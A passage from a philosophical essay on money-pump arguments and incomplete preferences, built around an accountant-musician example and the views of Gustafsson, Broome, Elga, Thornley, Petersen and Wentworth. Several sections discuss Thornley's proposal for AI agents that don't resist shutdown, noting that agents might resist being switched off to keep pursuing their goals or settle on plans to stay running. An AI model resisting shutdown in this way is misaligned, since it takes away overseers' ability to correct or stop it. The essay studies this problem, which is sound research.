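Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't be the only reason to adopt the policy, because an agent could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences. That is fair, but the policy also avoids the pumps, so the wish to avoid them can't be the only reason to have complete preferences either.

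The past does seem to matter in some cases. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her.

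The accountant could try the same move and say that A- is worse when she has given up A to get it. But fairness matters to the children, while it is hard to say what is bad about having given up A except that A- pays less. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about having given up A for its own sake. If the accountant did care about it, she would also have different preferences from the ones we gave her, since she would prefer B to A- whenever she had turned down A.

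### Broome on intentions

In *Are Intentions Reasons? And How Should We Cope with Incommensurable Values?* (2001), John Broome offers another way to connect the two choices. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac up a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome supposes that the values of obeying God and saving Isaac are so different that neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Abraham may therefore choose either, and he sets out. At the foot of the mountain he reconsiders. Turning back now would be worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust.

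Abraham's case has the structure of the souring pump. Staying at home is A, sacrificing Isaac is B, and turning back is A-. If sacrificing Isaac and turning back are also incommensurable, then setting out and later turning back each seem permissible, but together they leave Abraham worse off than if he had stayed at home.

Broome denies that Abraham's intention gives him a reason to go on. If it did, people could create reasons for doing things just by deciding to do them. In his view, a person who intends to do something is required to do it unless he repudiates the intention. It would therefore be irrational for Abraham to turn back while he still intends to obey, even though the intention doesn't make obeying any better.

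This also helps with the musicians. The former accountant may have joined the orchestra intending to stay, while the music graduate may have made no plans beyond the first season. If so, their present intentions differ, which can explain why only one of them must refuse the accountancy job without appealing to an option that neither can get. This explanation is consistent with separability, which excludes other parts of the tree from consideration at node 2 but not a person's present intentions.

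However, the former accountant can repudiate her intention. If she does so because the orchestra has turned out to be unbearable, nobody would object. But she might repudiate it simply because she has no more reason to stay than to go back, and then Broome's requirement no longer applies. To ensure she avoids A-, we would need a further rule against giving up intentions without a reason, and Gustafsson could ask what reason she has to follow that rule. Broome's account therefore explains why people who keep their intentions don't move from A to A-, but it doesn't show that everyone must keep them.

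### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga describes a related problem for people who have no exact probability for some hypothesis H. Someone offers such a person two bets, one right after the other, and she knows in advance that both offers are coming. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

| What she accepts | If H is true | If H is false |
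|---|---|---|
| The first bet only | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| The second bet only | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both bets | Wins $5 | Wins $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If she gave H an exact probability x, the first bet would have an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, and the second would have an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars. The first is worth taking if x is below 0.6, and the second if x is above 0.4. Every probability is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so she would always take at least one.

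Now suppose her probability for H is spread from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of the first bet then runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of the second from −$7.50 up to $10. She has a gap between taking each bet and leaving it. If this permits her to refuse both, she can end with nothing when she could have had a sure $5 by taking both.

Like the accountant, she misses a gain and pays nobody. But the forward-looking policy doesn't prevent her from missing it. She may refuse the first bet because she can still take the second, and she has a gap between the second bet alone and a sure $5. After she has refused the first bet, she can no longer get the $5, so only the backward-looking policy requires her to take the second. The sweetening pump is easier to escape because the accountant gives up her raise in a single choice.

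Elga considers two rules that would forbid the agent to refuse both bets. The first permits her to refuse either bet, but not both. Elga objects that if she has refused the first bet, and nothing is wrong with refusing the second, then she can complete the forbidden pair without doing anything wrong at the time. The second rule requires her to take the second bet because she refused the first. Elga objects that her earlier refusal changed nothing she cares about. It didn't make her richer or poorer, and it gave her no evidence about H. If nobody had offered her the first bet, she would have been free to refuse the second.

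Elga concludes that rational people must have exact probabilities. Sarah Moss replies in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) that people with imprecise probabilities can rationally change their minds. Someone might refuse the first bet because she is inclined to think that H is true, then take the possibility that H is false more seriously and refuse the second. If she has really changed her mind, giving up the $5 needn't show that she was irrational at any point.

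This is plausible for large decisions that people make years apart, but less so for two bets offered within a minute. The accountant can't use it to defend staying at A, because she makes only one choice.

### Has she completed her preferences after all?

An accountant who follows the Caprice Rule in the souring pump refuses to trade B for A-, just as she would if she preferred B. A critic might say that she has in effect replaced the gap with a preference. Defenders of Completeness would welcome this criticism, because if people have to change their preferences to escape a pump, the original preferences still look irrational. Gustafsson makes this point about resolute agents who revise their preferences.

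In the numerical model, if the accountant weights money at m and love at 1 − m, B beats A- whenever 10(1 − m) is greater than 9m, which means m is below 10/19, or about 0.526. She started with values of m from 0.4 to 0.6. Even if she has narrowed that range to values below 0.526, as the critic might say, she would still have a gap between A and B, because some of the remaining values favour A and others favour B.

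But the rule does not narrow the range in this way. Suppose she is also offered a mixed career, part accountancy and part music teaching, that scores 3 for love and 6 for money. B beats the mixed career on every weighting in the narrower range, so an agent who had narrowed her range would have to refuse it. The Caprice Rule lets her accept it, because A is the only option she has turned down and she has a gap between A and the mixed career. The rule restricts her choices based on what she has turned down, without changing how she compares love with money.

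Thornley also describes a way to detect the gap from outside. Suppose we know an agent prefers A plus a dollar to A.

1. We offer her a choice between A and B, and she takes A.
2. We offer to swap A for B, and she agrees. If she doesn't act against her preferences, she has no strict preference between A and B.
3. We offer to swap B for A with an extra dollar. If she refuses, she has a gap, because the dollar would have broken a tie.

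The backward-looking policy lets her refuse at the last step, because she has turned down A, B and now A with a dollar, and she prefers none of these to B. An agent can therefore follow the policy and still behave in a way that complete preferences would not allow. But the test assumes that her preferences are transitive, as the small-improvement argument does, and that we already know one of them. If we had only a record of her choices, we could always make up a utility function that fitted them.

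A subtler version of the objection is that the rule completes her preferences gradually. One participant in the online discussion of Thornley's proposal compared this to a program that calculates each value only when it is needed. Each time the agent chooses between options she has no preference between, her choice adds a preference, so she expects to fill the gaps eventually.

Thornley partly agrees. He says that an agent's preferences become complete for practical purposes once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, she has turned down something she strictly prefers to one of the pair. This might take a very long time or never happen. For example, after the accountant turns down A, the policy stops her from swapping B for A-, but she may still swap B for A or A+. If she also turns down A+, she may still accept the same job at slightly higher pay than A+ offers.

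### Petersen and Wentworth on restricted choices

Petersen calls this worry the Trammelling Concern: after enough choices, an agent with gaps might behave like one with complete preferences. Following Bradley, he distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what she actually does. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might set off towards a bale of hay and away from a bucket of water. We can then predict that it will end up at the hay, but its preferences permitted either direction, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers hay.

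In the discussion that accompanies *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On his view, Petersen has moved the restriction to the first moment rather than removed it.

Petersen replies that even the first choice doesn't fit complete preferences. An agent choosing among A, A+ and B might take B once and A+ the next time. Indifference between A+ and B would explain both choices, but an indifferent agent offered A+, B and an improved B would have to take the improved B, while an agent with gaps might still take A+. A single path through a decision tree can fit some complete ranking, but no complete, transitive ranking fits everything the agent's preferences permit.

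Wentworth and Petersen are partly asking different questions. Wentworth is interested in Thornley's proposal for artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. Thornley wants such an agent to have gaps between outcomes in which people shut it down at different times, so that the agent won't give anything up to bring about one or prevent another. If an agent has settled on a plan that involves staying switched on, it is little comfort that a different plan was also permissible. Petersen agrees that his rule alone would not make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal has further conditions, and Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met them all would behave.

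He does prove that some freedom remains even when the agent gets offers she had never thought of. He sorts the options into classes where she can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. If there are no chance events and her preferences are transitive, her choice stays free among at least as many options as there are classes. If we consider only small changes in pay, the accountant has two classes, one for accountancy and one for music.

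But the theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, and in the numerical model it isn't. She can compare A with the same job at a money score of 15, and she can compare that version with B, but she can't compare A with B. If the options include pay rises this large, they no longer fall into separate classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Another participant used the sweetening pump to object to Petersen's view. An agent who knows about both offers always takes B at node 1, even though it has a gap between A and B. The critic took this to show that the agent reliably chooses one incomparable option over the other, as it would if it had a preference. Petersen replied that the agent may still end with either B or A+, and that neither is required.

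The critic is right about what happens at node 1, and this could matter for shutdown if an agent had to pass through one kind of outcome to reach a better version of another. But the accountant takes B there because she can then either keep it or move to A+. If the firm withdrew its offer to take her back, she would be free to keep A, whereas someone who preferred B to A would still have to leave.

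## Choosing when later offers are uncertain

Until now, the accountant has usually known what the firm would offer her if she left. Most people wouldn't know that. Wentworth raises this uncertainty as an objection to Thornley's Caprice Rule. To compare sequences of trades, an agent has to know which trades will be available, and thinking about the future doesn't guarantee that it will. When someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza for their mushroom one, they don't yet know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

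### Committing to trades in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David make a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each swap makes the person who promised to allow it worse off, but if both happen, John and David end up with pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom. The promises also fill the gaps in the committee's preferences, because it now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

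The contract can be a bad deal for one of them if his swap comes up much more often than the other's. To fix this, Wentworth and Lorell randomise the contract. When John and David sign, they use a chance device to settle whether each promise will bind. They set the odds so that they are exactly as likely to end with anchovy as before, and the only overall change is that some probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

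Suppose a pizzeria sends them anchovy with probability 0.8 and mushroom with probability 0.2. If they get mushroom, somebody always offers to swap it for anchovy. After that, somebody offers pepperoni with probability 0.5, but only in exchange for anchovy. With the utilities given earlier, the possible agreements work out as follows.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
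|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so they veto both swaps | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both promises bind | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| John's binds, David's binds with probability 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would refuse the second agreement, which leaves him slightly worse off. Under the third, both gain 0.2.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable odds exist for any three options with the pattern the sweetening pump needs. We start with both commitments certain. If this makes B more likely than before, we lower the chance that the agent is committed to swapping A for B. If it makes B less likely, we lower the chance that the agent is committed to swapping B for A+. The probability of B changes continuously as we do this, so at some point it returns to its original value. One of the two commitments stays certain throughout, which is enough to break the pattern. They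 conclude that an agent has an incentive to keep committing itself until a utility function can represent its preferences, unless bargaining breaks down first.

The proof assumes that the agent had some chance of ending with B anyway. An accountant who trades only for what she strictly prefers has no such chance, because she starts with A and keeps it. Suppose the firm would take her back only half the time. Any commitment to leave then gives her some chance of B, whatever she commits to at node 2, because half the time she will have no offer to accept. She therefore can't move probability from A to A+ without also moving some to B.

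Wentworth and Lorell mention other limits. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that suit them both, though a bet or some insurance might fix this. And if their expectations change, they need to have committed to a policy that can change too, rather than to a fixed ranking. The need for a changeable policy makes it less clear that John and David have completed their preferences. They rank anchovy above mushroom because they might exchange anchovy for pepperoni, and if the pepperoni seller closed, they would have no reason to keep that ranking.

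### Treating the offer as a gamble

Thornley replies to Wentworth that an agent can still plan if it can put a probability on each offer. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm will invite the accountant back, and that she would accept with probability p. Leaving is then the lottery

0.5p(A+) + (1 − 0.5p)(B).

At node 1 she compares this lottery with A. She takes whichever she prefers, and may take either if she has a gap between them. In a larger tree she works backwards in the same way, replacing each later choice with the lottery she expects it to produce.

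The case for leaving is strongest if she would certainly accept, so that p is 1. Leaving then scores 5.3 and 5.2 on the two weightings, the same as when she was going to toss a coin at node 2. A scores 6 and 4, so she may keep it. She could have chosen not to toss the coin, but she cannot control whether the firm invites her back. Even if she is sure to accept, she is required to leave only if the chance of an offer is above the earlier threshold of 10/13.

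Precautionary backward induction forbade her to stay when the offer was certain, but now it too permits her to stay, at least if we apply the rule to lotteries. If she leaves, she could rationally choose either B for certain or an even chance of A+ or B, and she prefers neither of these prospects to A.

People with complete preferences can now end at A too. If someone weights money at m and love at 1 − m, A scores 10m, and leaving with the intention of accepting any offer scores 5 + 0.5m. She prefers to stay if m is above 10/19 (about 0.526). Someone who uses only weighting 1 therefore stays, even though she looks ahead and her preferences have no gaps.

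Suppose the accountant and her colleague with complete preferences both stay, and a month later the firm starts inviting former staff back on better pay. Both would rather have had A+, and both may be disappointed. But the colleague chose what she preferred, the accountant chose something she was permitted to choose, and neither could count on the raise. They are more like Thornley's man without a lottery ticket than like someone who ignored a guaranteed raise. The accountant's disappointment is no evidence against her preferences, since her colleague could feel the same.

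An agent might also never have thought of the second offer, and so have given it no probability. In a footnote to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers such an agent in the sweetening pump. The agent may keep A and then find out that it could have done better. Petersen attributes this mainly to its lack of awareness, because an agent with complete preferences and no reason to choose between A and B could just as arbitrarily keep A and come to regret it.

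### Whether staying is still dominated

One participant in the online discussion objected that staying is dominated even when the offer is uncertain, because leaving might turn out better and can't turn out worse. If the offer comes, an accountant who has left can take A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't come, she has B, which is not worse than A. Strong Competitiveness, the principle that Bales and colleagues suggest, would also require her to leave.

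In reply, Thornley separates two relations between lotteries:

- X statewise-dominates Y if X's outcome is at least as preferred as Y's in every state of the world, and strictly preferred in some state.
- X statewise-pseudodominates Y if, in every state, X's outcome is at least as preferred as Y's or there is a gap between them, and it is strictly preferred in some state.

Leaving pseudodominates staying but doesn't dominate it, because the accountant has a preferential gap between A and B if no offer comes. Thornley expects advanced agents to avoid dominated lotteries, but sees no reason for them to avoid all pseudodominated ones, since these can still be better in some respect that the agent cares about. *There are no coherence theorems* likewise counts a strategy as dominated only if it is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Staying is better for money, with a score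 of 10 against an expected 5.5 for leaving.

He also points out that an agent who always preferred the pseudodominating lottery would have cyclic preferences. We can check this with one coin toss and four options.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Music for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B- | A+ |
| Accountancy for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A- | B+ |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it, and the second gamble pseudodominates getting music for certain. For example, music beats the first gamble on heads, and on tails there is a gap between B and A+. Heads and tails stay fixed throughout, contrary to the participant's suspicion that the cycle depended on switching the states between comparisons.

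Anyone who calls the accountant irrational on these grounds therefore has to recommend a cycle of strict preferences, which would give her the same problems as the professor. Strong Competitiveness avoids an outright contradiction, since it concerns choices and implies nothing about what to choose when all four options are available together. But if she faced the options in pairs, it would require her to choose in a circle. It would also require her to leave the firm for a one-in-a-million chance of coming back on slightly better pay.

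### Who gains from a commitment

Wentworth and Lorell find it odd that John and David think ahead when they sign their contract but ignore the future whenever they consider a trade. Thornley turns this into a dilemma. If an agent knows about the later offers and thinks ahead, it can avoid A in the sweetening pump without a commitment. If it doesn't think ahead, it never realises that it has missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

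The participant who thought staying was dominated tried to escape the dilemma by appealing to regret. He said he would regret ending at A even if A and B were incomparable, so he would try to become an agent who never ended there. He added a choice before node 1 where the agent can pay to complete its preferences.

Suppose an accountant is certain of both offers but would toss a coin at each node. She would end with A half the time, and with B and A+ a quarter of the time each. If she instead commits to leaving A for B, and then to accepting the raise to A+ with probability three quarters, her chance of B stays at a quarter and her chance of A+ rises to three quarters. The commitment replaces a half chance of A with a half chance of A+, which has one extra point of money, so she should pay up to half a point for it.

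The participant later accepted that this doesn't work against an agent who follows the Caprice Rule, because such an agent never keeps A in this pump. The accountant would be paying to protect herself from the result of her own coin toss. If she foresees regret at A clearly enough to pay for a commitment, she can also see that she should leave, and leaving is free.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their set-up makes sense if someone with foresight chooses the preferences of an agent without it, or if evolution or a training process shapes those preferences. They ask about artificial agents because of Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains his argument that many agents would otherwise resist because they expect to do more good if they keep running. He wants to give agents preferential gaps, which would be of little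 use if capable agents tended to fill them.

For this purpose, it matters what such agents will be like, whether or not rationality requires it. Thornley distinguishes these two questions in *There are no coherence theorems*, and the distinction affects what the commitment argument can prove. If a designer fixes some of a short-sighted agent's choices in advance, the results may well be better by the agent's own ranking. It doesn't follow that the agent was irrational to have gaps in its preferences, or that it would fill them if left alone. The designer might also have a good reason to keep the gaps, as Thornley does.

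### Two pumps the agent can't tell apart

Thornley's example of a designer and two pumps also shows a limit on what a commitment can achieve. In one pump, an agent that chooses A misses A+, and in the other, an agent that chooses B misses B+. If the pumps are equally likely, settling a short-sighted agent's choice between A and B leaves its chance of a dominated result at one half. If one pump is rarer, the designer can settle the choice so that this chance falls to the probability of the rarer pump. To lower it further, he has to give the agent foresight.

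Thornley adds that a lower chance of a dominated result isn't always an improvement. Consider an agent with complete preferences who holds A and can swap it for A-. With probability 0.6 the swap leads to A+, and with probability 0.4 the agent is left with A-. If the agent always swaps, it gets a dominated result 40 per cent of the time. If it never swaps, it gets one 60 per cent of the time. Suppose A+ is worth 1 more than A, and A- is worth 10 less. Always swapping then loses an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 compared with keeping A.

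This is a good point, but it also weakens his calculation about the two pumps, which counts only dominated results. Wentworth and Lorell's claim is about how likely each outcome is. Suppose the two pumps are equally likely and the agent tosses a coin at every choice. The designer could leave the agent's first choice to the coin and commit the agent only to accepting the improved option at the second.

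| Second choice | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Always take the improved option | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The chance of a dominated result is still one half, but probability has moved from A to A+ and from B to B+. If B+ is the musician's career with a money score of 1, the expected score rises from 5.15 to 5.3 on weighting 1 and from 5.1 to 5.2 on weighting 2. The agent now prefers A+ to B and B+ to A, so a utility function can represent its preferences by giving A and B the same value, and A+ and B+ the same value. Thornley's calculation shows that a designer gains nothing by settling in advance between A and B when the pumps are equally likely, but it doesn't refute the claim that some commitment would help a short-sighted agent.

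### Whether small decision trees are misleading

Wentworth objects more generally that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. He observes that in all of Thornley's counterexamples the agent is merely indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He suspects this is because a small tree implicitly assigns most trades a probability of zero. He expects the problem to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade.

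He is right that the size of the tree can matter. The accountant with an uncertain offer couldn't gain from the contract because she had only one way to get B, whereas John and David could gain because the pizzeria might have sent them anchovy anyway.

But a larger tree also gives an agent more later offers to consider when it plans. If John and David have mushroom and look ahead, they can see that swapping it for anchovy gives them an even chance of keeping anchovy or moving on to pepperoni. John's expected utility from the swap is 2, the same as from mushroom, and David's rises from 1 to 2.5. Neither has a reason to veto the first swap, so they don't need a contract to make it. Thornley's method allows for any number of uncertain offers, and he adds that an agent who gets the probabilities wrong won't know it, so the error won't lead it to change its preferences. In a very large tree, though,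 few agents could work out all the lotteries, and some would have to rely on simpler rules.

A probability of zero isn't always an artefact of a small tree, either. Another participant imagined that John prefers freedom to prison and prison to death, and that John and David would each rather live than let the other live in his place. In theory, they could trade John in prison and David dead for John dead and David alive, and then trade that for John free and David dead. Nobody can offer them those trades, because each would require bringing a dead man back to life. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't handle trades that have no chance of happening. Leaving a profession is less final than dying, but someone who leaves may never get back in.

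Wentworth's complaint has more force against an agent who makes many similar choices. Suppose the accountant faces the uncertain offer repeatedly, and each time tosses a coin between staying for good and leaving for good. Neither plan is dominated on a single occasion. But over the series she averages 5 on both weightings, when she could have averaged 5.3 and 5.2 by always leaving and accepting any offer that came. If her scores add up and she can randomise, any policy that she can't improve on both weightings at once is the best on some single weighting between them.

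So an agent who plans for a long series and wastes nothing will choose as though it had settled on an exchange rate between love and money. It can start with any rate in the range, so this doesn't show that it had a complete ranking beforehand. The result also depends on adding up the scores, which is reasonable for a trader who makes thousands of small exchanges but much less so for a person who chooses a career once or twice in her life.

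## Testing a pump that would force a loss

In the sweetening pump, the accountant can avoid A by taking B, which goes against none of her preferences. A stronger argument for Completeness would describe a case where rationality requires her to take a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents such a case, the Precaution Money Pump, and Gustafsson's argument for Completeness depends on it.

### Why he needs a longer pump

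The souring pump doesn't force a loss either, since an agent who uses precautionary backward induction keeps A at node 1. Gustafsson then considers a pump from Hammond that precaution doesn't solve. The agent first decides whether to face a later choice between A- and B or one between A and B-, a souring of B. Either way, she may end with a worse version of something the other branch offered, so precaution can't rule out either branch. But she may also end with A or B and lose nothing. The exploiter may only have swapped one for the other, so Gustafsson doesn't think this is a plausible way to exploit anyone.

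The Precaution Money Pump has four nodes, and it exploits the caution that protected the agent in the souring pump.

### The four offers

Suppose the accountant has her old job, A, and a recruiter will make her up to four offers. If she accepts one, the offers stop. If she refuses them all, she keeps A and pays nothing. She knows all this in advance.

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
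| 1 | She pays 1 point of money and keeps her job (A-) | She goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | She pays 2 points of money and keeps her job (A--) | She goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | She joins the orchestra (B) | She goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | She joins the orchestra on worse terms (B-) | She keeps her job and pays nothing (A) |

Let the worse terms at node 4 lower the musician's love score from 10 to 9. The five outcomes then score as follows.

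| Outcome | (love, money) | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A- | (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A-- | (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| B- | (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 |

She prefers A to A-, A- to A--, and B to B-. Her preferences have a gap between each version of accountancy and each version of music. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer.

- **Node 4:** She has a gap between A and B-, so neither choice is irrational.
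- **Node 3:** If she refuses B, she may end with B-, which she likes less than B. She can't end with anything she prefers to B, because she has a gap between A and B. Precaution therefore requires her to take B.
- **Node 2:** She expects to take B at node 3, so she is in effect choosing between A-- and B. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
- **Node 1:** If she refuses A-, she may end with A--, which she likes less. The only other outcome she could rationally reach is B, which she doesn't prefer to A-. Precaution therefore requires her to take A-.

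So she pays a point of money to keep a job she could have kept for free. This time the payment is required, so the principle that preferences are irrational if they force an agent into irrationality seems to apply.

The payment need not be small. The gap between accountancy and music closes when the accountant's money score falls to 6⅔, so the recruiter could take almost 3⅓ points at node 1 and still take a slightly larger payment at node 2. Gustafsson adds that if the pattern of preferences survives small differences in money, one can extend the scheme backwards until the first payment is ruinous.

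This pump works only if each option can be made slightly worse without the agent coming to prefer the other, whereas the sweetening pump only needs two versions of one option. Suppose that any worsening of the orchestra job, however slight, made the accountant prefer A to it. She would then keep A at node 4, so refusing B would carry no risk. Gustafsson therefore has to assume that rational agents respond symmetrically to sourings. He considers an exception in which someone can't compare existing with never having existed. The symmetry may fail there because there may be no slightly worse way of never existing. He sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could occur in decisions the agent might face.

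### Whether she has to trust herself after a mistake

If precaution makes it irrational to refuse B, the accountant can reach node 4 only by making a mistake. Gustafsson doubts that people must keep trusting themselves after a mistake, so he can't assume that she would choose rationally at node 4. He gives a second version of the argument that avoids this assumption.

Suppose she can reach every node without choosing irrationally. She would then still be rational at node 4 and could take either A or B-. But that makes it irrational to refuse B at node 3, which contradicts the supposition. So she can't reach node 4 without choosing irrationally.

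Now suppose that she can reach node 3 without a mistake. She would take B there, which leaves her free at node 2 either to take A-- or to go on. Precaution then makes it irrational to refuse A- at node 1, which is again a contradiction. The remaining possibility is that she can reach node 2 without a mistake but can't go on from there without one. In that case she would take A-- at node 2, and since she prefers A- to A--, it was irrational to refuse A- at node 1.

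Every supposition on which she rationally refuses the first offer therefore fails. This deals with the worry about trust, but it still uses precaution.

### Deriving the precaution

The pump doesn't need the general rule of precautionary backward induction. A narrower principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, is enough. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a node where she will choose between X- and Y. The principle requires her to take X if four conditions hold:

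- X- is a souring of X;
- she prefers X to X-;
- she does not prefer Y to X-;
- she knows what decision problem she faces.

At node 3, X is B, X- is B-, and Y is A. At node 1, X is A-, X- is A--, and Y is B. The principle fits node 1 less exactly, because node 2 amounts to a choice between A-- and B only because she expects to take B at node 3.

Gustafsson derives the principle from four others. Two of these, Decision-Tree Separability and the Principle of Rational Decomposition, are already familiar. Under the second, an irrational series of choices must involve an irrational choice, belief or preference.

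Another principle is the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Under it, an agent's series of choices violates a requirement of rationality if she knowingly passes up X and then takes X-, although she prefers X. It is broader than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free, which applies only if the agent would have got X by walking away. An accountant who walks away from the recruiter gets A. If she refuses B and then takes B-, she hasn't paid for something she could have kept by walking away, but her choices still violate the broader principle.

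The last is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, which holds that whether an agent's choice, beliefs and preferences at a node are rational does not depend on what she would in fact choose later. Her beliefs about her later choices may still matter. In 2016, Gustafsson held that trading A for B in the souring pump was irrational if the agent went on to take A-, but would have been permissible if she had kept B. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

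We can follow the derivation at node 3.

1. Suppose the accountant refuses B and is not irrational in any way.
2. Consider what would be true if she took B- at node 4. Her beliefs and preferences would be the same as they actually are, so by Future-Choice Independence they would still be rational.
3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, refusing B and then taking B- would be an irrational series of choices.
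4. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of those two choices would be irrational.
5. By Separability, taking B- would not be irrational, because she can no longer get B and does not prefer A to B-.
6. Refusing B would therefore be irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, it is irrational whatever she does at node 4, which contradicts the first step.

Gustafsson assumes that her preferences are rational in order to test that assumption, so the argument isn't circular. If her gaps are rational, she has to follow precaution and pay for A. Since he thinks rational preferences can't force anyone to do that, he concludes that her gaps are irrational. This conclusion is only as secure as the principles that led to precaution.

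### A later choice that she can make well

The obvious objection is that the accountant doesn't have to protect herself from node 4, because nobody can make her take B-. If she wants to keep A, she can refuse B and then B-. It seems odd to tell her that she must join the orchestra because she might otherwise accept a worse job there.

If A and B were equally good, even a tiny risk of B- would be a reason to take B, but that risk doesn't settle the choice when there is a gap between A and B. Suppose she thinks she would keep A at node 4 with probability q. On weighting 1, refusing B has an expected score of 3.6 + 2.4q, and taking it scores 4. On weighting 2, refusing B has an expected score of 5.4 − 1.4q, and taking it scores 6. Taking B is always better on weighting 2, but refusing it is better on weighting 1 if q is above 1/6. In that case, she may refuse B if she compares expected scores.

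Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about what the agent believes she will do. If its premises are true, they are true even when she is certain that she will choose well. He is right that none of the six steps mentions such a belief, but perhaps the premises should. The Irrationality of Single Sourings requires the agent to know which options she will have, but places no condition on what she expects to do with them. Suppose the accountant has excellent evidence that she will keep A. She refuses B for that reason and then, to her surprise, takes B-. The outcome is bad, but it is hard to see why her refusal was irrational when she made it.

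Rabinowicz raised a similar difficulty for Rational Decomposition, which Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Rabinowicz treats an agent with gaps in her preferences as undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A- and A ≻ A- ≻ B. In the souring pump, the first ranking supports trading A for B and the second supports trading B for A-, but each ranking counts against making both trades. Gustafsson objected that the agent would have to be myopic to make the first trade on this basis. Rabinowicz then suggested giving her a confident but false belief that she would keep B.

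Gustafsson relies here on his main defence of the principle, that a ban on the whole series would not guide her at any particular moment. This may be reasonable, but it doesn't show that her first trade was the mistake. We could equally conclude, as Hedden would, that the series was unfortunate but not irrational, which would make the Irrationality of Single Sourings false in such cases.

A defender might say that this excuses her too easily. Her loss wasn't bad luck, like losing a fair bet, since she chose B- freely and knew what she had turned down. That seems right, and it is a reason to look for a fault somewhere, but it doesn't follow that she was at fault when she refused B.

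### What happens if she chooses by plan

If the accountant compares whole plans at node 1, she has five possible outcomes. She rejects A- and A-- because she prefers A, and she rejects B- because she prefers B. She may therefore plan to keep A or to take B, and in either case she begins by refusing to pay.

Suppose she plans to keep A. She refuses A- and A-- because she prefers A. She also refuses B at node 3 and B- at node 4, although she has a preferential gap between each of these and A. Unlike the professor with cyclic preferences, she never has to turn down something she prefers to what she will get.

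Even if she doesn't hold herself to the plan, she won't pay the recruiter, because at nodes 1 and 2 the plan to keep A is still available and better than paying. The worst she can do is refuse B and then end up with B- at node 4. The backward-looking part of the Caprice Rule would prevent this, but Gustafsson rejects that part.

The forward-looking part is compatible with Separability and already forbids her to pay, because she will be able to settle on A. Gustafsson would deny that she can count on getting A, since she would have to refuse B at node 3, which he thinks is irrational. So his reply again depends on precaution at node 3.

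If we drop precaution at node 3 but keep the general rule everywhere else, the outcomes she could rationally reach by refusing A-- are A, B and B-. She prefers A to A--, and she doesn't prefer A-- to any of the three, so precaution forbids her to take A--. For the same reason, it forbids her to take A- at node 1. The general rule therefore requires her to pay only if precaution also applies at node 3.

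The fault that Gustafsson was looking for may also lie in the agent's plans. According to Rational Decomposition, when a series of choices goes wrong, only beliefs, preferences and choices can be at fault. But an agent also has intentions and ways of settling choices where she has no preference. *Choosing how to choose* calls these ways picking strategies and discusses them for people with imprecise probabilities. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the decisions they expect to face, such people should not pick at random among the options that their decision rule leaves open. A defender of the rule can accept this, because a reason against a picking strategy need not be a reason against any particular option.

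The result doesn't apply directly to the accountant, who has no uncertainty about the recruiter's offers, but the distinction is still useful. We can criticise how she plans to settle node 4 if she refuses B with no idea of what she will do next, or means to toss a coin between A and B-, but not if she firmly intends to keep A. This suggests the more modest rule that one shouldn't pass up an option unless one intends to avoid its sourings. The rule depends on what she intends at the time, so it is consistent with Future-Choice Independence. It also lets her refuse all four offers.

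Gustafsson could still ask what is wrong with giving up the intention at node 4. If the agent drops it for no reason and takes B-, the modest rule no longer applies. Broome's requirement had the same problem. A critic then has to say either that dropping an intention for no reason is irrational or that the agent did nothing irrational. Neither answer is entirely comfortable, but both seem easier to accept than a requirement to pay for A.

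### What the two weightings recommend

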